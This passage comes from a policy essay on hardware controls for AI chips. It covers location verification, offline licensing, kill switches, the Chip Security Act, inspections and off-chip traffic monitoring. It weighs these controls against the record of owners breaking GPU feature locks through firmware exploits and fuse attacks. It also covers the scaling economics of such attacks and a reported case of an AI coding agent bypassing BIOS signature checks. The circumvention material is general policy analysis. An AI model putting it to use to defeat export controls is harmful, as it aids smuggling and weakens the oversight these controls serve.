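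Nvidia already has a tool of this type, Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025. It assesses location from data reported by the server and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. By then, it covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and says it will also keep checking customers' sites in person.

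A location check cannot stop a chip from running. A smuggler can keep the chip offline, and the regulator then learns only that it has stopped responding. Brass and Aarne also describe "region locking", in which a chip disables itself if nobody can verify its location. Region locking would need the same protection as a licence check, because the owner would again have a reason to alter the firmware.

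### How ready the designs are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale in April 2026. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that only engineering work remains. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and for a "speculative" one there is no clear way to build it. The table shows these ratings and the layer each proposal would use.

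| Proposal | Where it would sit | What the owner would have to defeat | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Software, with a private key in the chip | Protection of the key | Near-term in software, requires R&D for strong tamper resistance |
| Offline licensing | Signed firmware | Signature check, rollback protection or licence record | Near-term on existing security features, requires R&D against determined attackers |
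| Performance counters | Existing circuits, reached through firmware | The firmware | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Separate processor in an enclosure | The enclosure or the processor's program | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Circuits across the chip | Most of the blocks, or a flaw they share | Requires R&D |
| Slow links outside an approved group of chips | The chip's networking | The limit itself, or the need for fast links | Speculative |

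The rating for offline licensing is for Ansari's closest category, in which a security processor on the chip checks a licence that a regulator renews. The counters have the same rating as the other on-chip meters, although they would probably be the quickest to adapt.

Ansari took the ratings from published research and chose the more cautious one where sources disagreed. The ratings mostly describe how close a mechanism is to existing, and nobody has yet tested most of these designs against an owner who wants to break them. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimated that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A new circuit spreads only as new chips replace old ones, but firmware can reach chips already in use if their owners install it.

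Of the proposed controls, a limit on the speed of links between chips is closest to an ordinary feature lock. One proposal would keep traffic between an approved group of chips and anything outside it below 1 GB per second, so that owners could not combine the chips into large clusters. Like the limit on the A800's NVLink speed, this one may matter less as training methods improve. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

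### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the leading US bill on chip tracking, would require exporters to protect advanced AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" that helps to show whether someone has diverted them, but it does not specify a layer. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines the mechanism to include software, firmware, hardware and physical security, as well as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate (CBO, 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. If the Commerce Department accepted audits alone, exporters could comply without changing the chips.

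Under the committee's text, the department would have to require a mechanism within a year of the bill becoming law, up from 180 days in the original May 2025 version. The department would also study stronger mechanisms and could then require them, but Rehman calculates that this might take about four years in total. Exporters would have to report chips whose location they could not confirm, including any with signs of tampering. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner could prepare for them.

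The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By July, lawmakers were trying to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing protested against the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the three bills needed only his approval to be added to the defence bill. By 4 December, the final text of the defence bill had not appeared and Congress had not passed it.

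The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips and cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence, announced less than three weeks later, makes Foster's account more believable.

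### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia has publicly objected mainly to controls that can disable a chip. Its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post against kill switches in August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned the company about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Reber argued that a kill switch in hardware would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He said phones that their owners can locate or erase remotely are not a fair comparison, because those functions are optional and the user controls them.

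Licensing avoids part of this problem because the chip stops when no licence arrives, so there is no "off" command for a hacker to send. But an attacker could still block the licences. Petrie acknowledges that destroying all the authorisation keys would disable the chips permanently, and that a network failure could interrupt licence delivery. The 2025 design therefore calls for backup keys in several places and licences that last for days. These precautions reduce the risk of an accident or attack, but chip owners would still depend on whoever issues the licences.

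That dependence is also a political problem. Ansari considers it the main objection to remote disablement, because many governments would not accept that a foreign power could switch off their chips. FlexHEG's designers suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

The objection is much weaker against location checks, which leave the chip running. In a fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act*, the bill's supporters reply that they also oppose kill switches and that the bill cannot be read as requiring them. If the final text keeps the clause ruling out that reading, the Act could not be used to impose offline licensing.

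Foster wants to go further. Reuters reported that his original plan included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to introduce a separate bill in 2027 requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Newsroom America reports that a chip would have to pass the licence check before it could connect. Unlike the Chip Security Act, such a law would depend on a lock that the chip's owner could profit from breaking.

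## Does the record show that controls must sit in silicon?

Supporters of controls on AI chips sometimes cite graphics cards as an encouraging precedent. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a funding call, gives Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining as an example of a rule that standard hardware security features enforce. It suggests that engineers could build similar systems to verify how people use AI chips. But mining software firms had fully broken that limit on all but the newest cards by May 2022, so the history of feature locks also supports a more pessimistic argument:

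1. Owners have defeated limits in every layer that they could alter.
2. Owners of AI chips will have at least as much skill and motive as owners of graphics cards.
3. A control on an AI chip must hold for the chip's useful life.
4. Controls on AI chips must therefore sit in silicon, with physical protection.

The conclusion also depends on a limit in silicon holding where others failed. The record supports only part of this argument. Owners reliably defeat a limit when they can alter the component that enforces it, but that component can be out of their reach even if it isn't a circuit on the chip.

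### How well vendors defended the broken locks

The failure of all ten unauthenticated locks is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about signed firmware, which owners possess but cannot freely change.

Vendors also secured many of these locks only as much as their profits required. AMD lost little when a few thousand hobbyists got a faster card, so it had no reason to spend heavily on preventing it. A government could demand much stronger security. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne et al., 2024), a report from the think tank CNAS, recommends paying outsiders to find flaws before anyone relies on a control, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of existing AI chips.

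But some of the broken locks relied on Nvidia's signed firmware, a serious defence that failed at least twice in 2026. The bug that unlocked the CMP 170HX was in a program for the secure coprocessor, which Nvidia relied on for far more than one mining card. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reported that a firmware exploit had removed a limit that halved the speed of some AI calculations on three generations of GeForce cards. The exploit doubled the peak rate of the RTX 4090's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. If the limit was present from the start, it had held for about eight years on the oldest cards and four on the RTX 4090.

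Apple's iPhone is a better example of a strong lock. In an essay on hardware controls, Rohlf (2024) accepts that the phone's security processor has largely withstood attack in recent years, but argues that attackers would invest more in defeating an export control because it would be worth much more than unlocking a phone. The iPhone therefore shows that a well-funded vendor can keep ordinary owners out for years, but not that it could keep out a government.

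### Which owners would attack

The financial motive can be large. Tom's Hardware called the CMP 170HX a $250 card in August 2026. By November, its article *Techie uses voltage glitching hack* put the price at $2,500, compared with $20,000 for an A100. At the November prices, a buyer could spend $2.5 million on 1,000 mining cards, plus the cost of converting them, and get chips roughly comparable to $20 million worth of A100s. The difference would pay for a team of specialists, whereas most people who broke feature locks worked in their spare time.

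Many owners of AI chips would nevertheless lose more than they gained by attacking the controls. A large cloud company needs its supplier's warranty and next generation of chips, and it has to obey the law where it operates. CNAS therefore considers three settings, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. Owners have little reason to attack in the first, need to hide any attack in the second, and don't need to hide it in the third. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that an open attacker can keep trying until something works, but a covert one loses if anybody notices a single attempt.

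Ansari instead sorts owners by what they are able to do:

| Owner | Likely attacks | What the control should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting | Altered firmware, disguised programs, flaws in the licence check | Make circumvention cost more than compliance |
| Well-funded groups in permissive countries | The same, plus physical attacks on selected chips | Make circumvention cost more than compliance |
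| States with chip laboratories | Editing or probing circuits, tampering with the supply chain | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Existing security features suit the companies in the first row. These features were built mostly for a different problem, protecting cloud customers who share a machine, and according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, they do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack. Researchers have repeatedly used physical attacks to defeat trusted execution environments, the protected areas of processors that are meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner.

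The claim about skill and motive is therefore true of smugglers and of governments that want to evade a restriction. It is doubtful for most companies that buy AI chips legally, and a control meant only for them would not need the same protection.

### When the user does not own the chip

Many AI developers rent chips from a cloud company and never touch them. The company can enforce a rule with ordinary software, because the customer does not control the computer that runs the software.

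Simple software controls already work in the cloud, which is the basis for doubting how much special hardware adds. Heim and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises, consider it highly feasible for cloud companies to monitor use through records they already keep, such as chip-hours, power use and network traffic. Cloud companies also routinely suspend accounts. The more ambitious hardware method, which would verify the details of a customer's work without seeing the customer's code or data, still needs research. Heim and colleagues judged that nobody could yet do this, even with the security features on current chips.

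The software method has two gaps. A customer can split a job among several cloud companies or move to a country with weaker rules, and a company that owns its chips has no cloud provider to monitor it. A rental contract can also give a customer much of an owner's power if it covers a whole machine with full administrative rights, since most full breaks of feature locks needed only control of the computer. Cloud companies would have to keep the enforcing software on equipment that such customers cannot access.

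### From one card to ten thousand

A hobbyist needs to unlock only one card, but someone training a large AI model needs thousands of chips that all run reliably for months, so a method that works for the hobbyist may be useless at that scale.

An attack costs less per chip when it is used on more chips. If finding a method costs F and applying it costs c per chip, the average cost per chip for n chips is F/n + c. Suppose a software flaw costs $5 million to find and almost nothing to reuse, while a physical method costs $1 million to develop and $2,000 per chip to apply. For ten chips, the software attack costs about $500,000 per chip and the physical one $102,000. For 10,000 chips, the software attack costs about $500 per chip and the physical one $2,100. An attack that is too expensive for a hobbyist can therefore be the cheapest choice for a large buyer.

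Rohlf draws the same distinction, arguing that attackers need to discover a memory bug shared by every chip only once, so designers should make them extract a different secret from each chip. One way is to derive each secret from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Ansari adds that editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for a state.

That is probably true of work that needs a chip laboratory, but cheaper physical attacks may scale better. Kate's attack on the CMP 170HX took between one and 48 hours per card. At 24 hours per card, 100 sets of equipment in parallel could attack 10,000 cards in 100 days. Leong put the parts at $8–10 per set, so 100 sets would cost at most $1,000. Soldering, ruined cards and wages would cost far more, but a well-funded group could afford them.

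The attack scales this well partly because the fuse changes are permanent. An attack that disturbed a licence check would have to work every time the chip requested a new licence, so each board would need equipment left attached to it.

Reliability is a further obstacle. Chips that train a model together usually wait for one another after each step, so one failure can stop the whole job. If an unlocked card crashed once every 1,000 hours on average, or about every six weeks, a job on 1,000 such cards would stop about once an hour. Developers save their progress regularly and can replace bad cards, but they would still lose much of their computing time.

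The evidence covers only small groups of cards. In *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, the speeds of eight unlocked cards differed by less than 2.5%, so the software unlock gave consistent results. The tester had rented those cards, so somebody was renting out unlocked cards by July 2026, no more than two months after Pry's paper. Nobody has published a test on hundreds or thousands of unlocked cards, or a large training run on any number of them.

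### Fused limits that software removed

The CMP 170HX is the clearest evidence against assuming that controls are safest in silicon. Even if fuses set its limits, as KOCPC reports, Pry's software attack removed several of them without changing a fuse. For these limits, the quality of the privileged code mattered more than whether the settings were stored permanently.

Kate's rule is that blowing a fuse should only add restrictions. A chip that followed this rule and gave software no way to override its fuses would probably have resisted both her attack and Pry's.

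The record supports putting controls in silicon, but only for permanent limits such as the slower links on the A800. A licence has to grant permissions, and the program or circuit that checks them can have a flaw. Building the check into the chip can make it smaller and harder to reach, but cannot make it work like a fuse, which only adds restrictions.

Rohlf expects a control built purely from circuits to be harder to defeat than one in firmware, though more expensive and less flexible. That seems right, since the owner could not rewrite the circuits and there would be less code to get wrong. Physical protection is less certain, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists defences against well-funded attackers, potentially including states, as an open problem.

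Authentication also seems to matter more than the choice of layer. The GTX 900 and GTX 10 series both kept their BIOS settings in rewritable memory, but the lock lasted only where the chip itself did the checking. A chip can therefore enforce a rule stored outside its silicon, provided the check starts from something the owner cannot alter.

### How long a control has to last

AI chips stay useful for years. The A100 was still expensive more than five years after the CMP 170HX went on sale, so a smuggler who unlocked an AI chip that old would still have something valuable.

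Whether a control must last that long depends on its purpose. If a government wants to delay a rival's access to the newest chips, a lock that holds for three years may achieve most of what it wants. If it wants to enforce a treaty or make theft pointless, it needs protection for as long as the chips can do important work. In either case, the lock may not have to stay unbroken the whole time, because the vendor may be able to repair it.

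The greatest weakness of controls in silicon is that they are hard to repair, as the GA100's fuse controller illustrates. Cryptography can also become obsolete, and Ansari notes that a chip whose circuits support only one cryptographic method may need replacing if that method stops being safe.

Regulators also could not adjust a limit fixed in a circuit. Ansari expects them to keep adjusting any limit based on computation, because more efficient training reduces the computation needed for a given ability. The FlexHEG design allows authorised parties to change its rules through firmware updates, according to *Can hardware save us from software*. But this brings back some of the risk that silicon was supposed to remove, since anyone who takes over the update process can also change the rules.

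Owners of graphics cards could keep a firmware unlock by refusing updates. CNAS proposes a hardened security module that would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date. This would be a large improvement over feature locks, but someone who had already bypassed the module could keep the chip offline and never install the new version. Rohlf warns that patching would be harder than for ordinary software because the chips would be in an adversary's hands.

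The choice between silicon and firmware also affects when a control could start. Ansari expects the most demanding mechanisms to take six to eight years or more to develop and spread. Governments can require them only while a few countries dominate advanced chip manufacturing, and in Ansari's pessimistic case that leverage erodes by about 2032. Mechanisms begun in 2026 might therefore be ready just as governments lost the ability to enforce them. Firmware for existing chips would be weaker, but it could be in use years earlier.

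### Inspections instead of perfect protection

A lock that an owner can break may still be useful if the owner cannot hide the damage. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for agreements between states, and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. CNAS also considers tamper-evident chips a promising and relatively feasible next step where inspectors can visit occasionally.

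This works against covert attackers because they must weigh the gain from cheating against the penalty for being caught. Cankaya cites a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If the gain is worth $100 million and the penalty $1 billion, a detection chance above 10% is enough to deter cheating.

Random sampling can achieve much higher chances than that. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and its owner has tampered with 1,000 of them. An inspector who checks 44 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one, if tampering always leaves a visible mark. If inspectors miss half of the altered chips they examine, they need to check about 90. If the owner altered only 100 chips, inspectors would have to check about 450 even if they never missed one, but 100 altered chips would also be much less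 useful to the owner.

Inspections can catch physical attacks more easily than software attacks. Kate's method permanently changes the fuses, so an inspector could compare them with the factory's record, as long as the owner hadn't taken over the firmware that reports their values. Popular AI describes the software patch for the same card as reversible, so an owner could remove a patch like that before the inspector arrived. Inspections can therefore provide some of a chip's physical security, but the chip still needs sound firmware and a record of past activity that the owner can't erase.

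Inspectors must also know where the chips are. CNAS would combine inspections with a system for tracking who owns each chip. Inspectors cannot sample a smuggled chip in an undeclared building, and an openly hostile government can refuse them entry. In those cases, only a control that disables the chip would help.

False alarms are another difficulty. A hardware fault or a bug in the inspection software may cause a check to fail, and an owner who expects inspectors to accept such excuses has less reason to fear a failed check. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test for common errors in advance and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

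### Monitoring from outside the chip

Better locks would not make rival governments trust the controls in each other's chips. China has little reason to trust a control inside an American chip, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to check chips for hidden changes as evidence that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can patch such changes after the chip is in use.

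Their alternative leaves the AI chips unchanged and monitors the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Devices on those cables hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the other government. The operator keeps the original data. Later, the other government can choose hashes at random and require the operator to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the traffic fits the work the operator declared.

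The two sides don't have to trust the same processor. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any computing, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the other government. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that no secrets were sent along with them. The splitter is much easier for both sides to inspect than a modern chip.

The equipment could also arrive much sooner than new AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. Cankaya aims for a complete system that can be deployed in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally below 1%. Nobody has yet shown that these goals can be met at full scale.

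Moving the decision outside the chip still requires physical security. Guards, cameras or sensors would have to ensure that all traffic passed through the monitored cables and that nobody altered the equipment. The devices also cannot stop a chip from running. Those at the data centre's boundary are meant to stop the operator from getting the results of secret work out unnoticed, but they do not directly prevent the work itself. The design does not cover undeclared data centres.

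Off-chip monitoring is therefore a serious alternative for a treaty between governments that agree to declare their data centres. It would do little about smuggled chips, where a location check or a licence is more relevant.

### Whether AI makes past intervals too optimistic

A lock may fail sooner now than a similar one did in the past. In October 2026, 404 Media reported on hobbyists who used AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, work that used to take volunteer teams years. Finding a flaw in a vendor's firmware requires some of the same skills.

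People are already using AI tools to attack firmware. *AI enthusiast mods BIOS with Claude Code* (Tyson, 2026) reported in August that an enthusiast had used an AI coding agent to defeat the signature checks on a laptop's BIOS and unlock 55 hidden settings. The checks used 2,048-bit RSA, and the agent almost certainly bypassed them rather than forging a signature. In November, *Overlocker uses vibecoded BIOS modification to target Intel's non-K overclocking restrictions* (Khullar, 2026) described a similar attempt to remove Intel's limits on processor speed, but did not confirm that it had worked. AI tools also helped one owner repeat Kate's attack within five days of its publication.

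Games are an unusually easy case because an AI agent can compile its version and automatically compare it with the original, thousands of times if necessary. A driver lock is similarly easy to test, because the function either works or doesn't. Experiments on signed firmware are slower and riskier, and a failed physical attack can destroy the card. AI is therefore likely to shorten the life of driver locks the most and well-designed circuits the least.

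How long a lock lasts also depends heavily on whether AI makes people start working on it sooner. The RTX 4090's lock lasted 18 months, but the known work on it took about four weeks. If AI had cut that work to one week, the lock would still have lasted more than 17 months. If AI had made the work easy enough for any owner to try on the first weekend, the lock might have failed within days. Earlier attempts would most weaken the protection of obscure products such as the BC-250, which lack of interest protected for years.

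It is too early to measure the effect. Several long-standing limits on Nvidia chips were broken between June and November 2026, but demand for AI hardware and a memory shortage had also made breaking them much more valuable. Neither Pry nor Kate is known to have depended on AI tools for the original discoveries.

Vendors can use the same tools to find flaws before they sell a chip, with the advantage of having the original source code and circuit designs. Signed firmware also lets them repair flaws that better tools reveal later. A control fixed in silicon in 2027, by contrast, would have to withstand whatever tools its owner could use in 2032.
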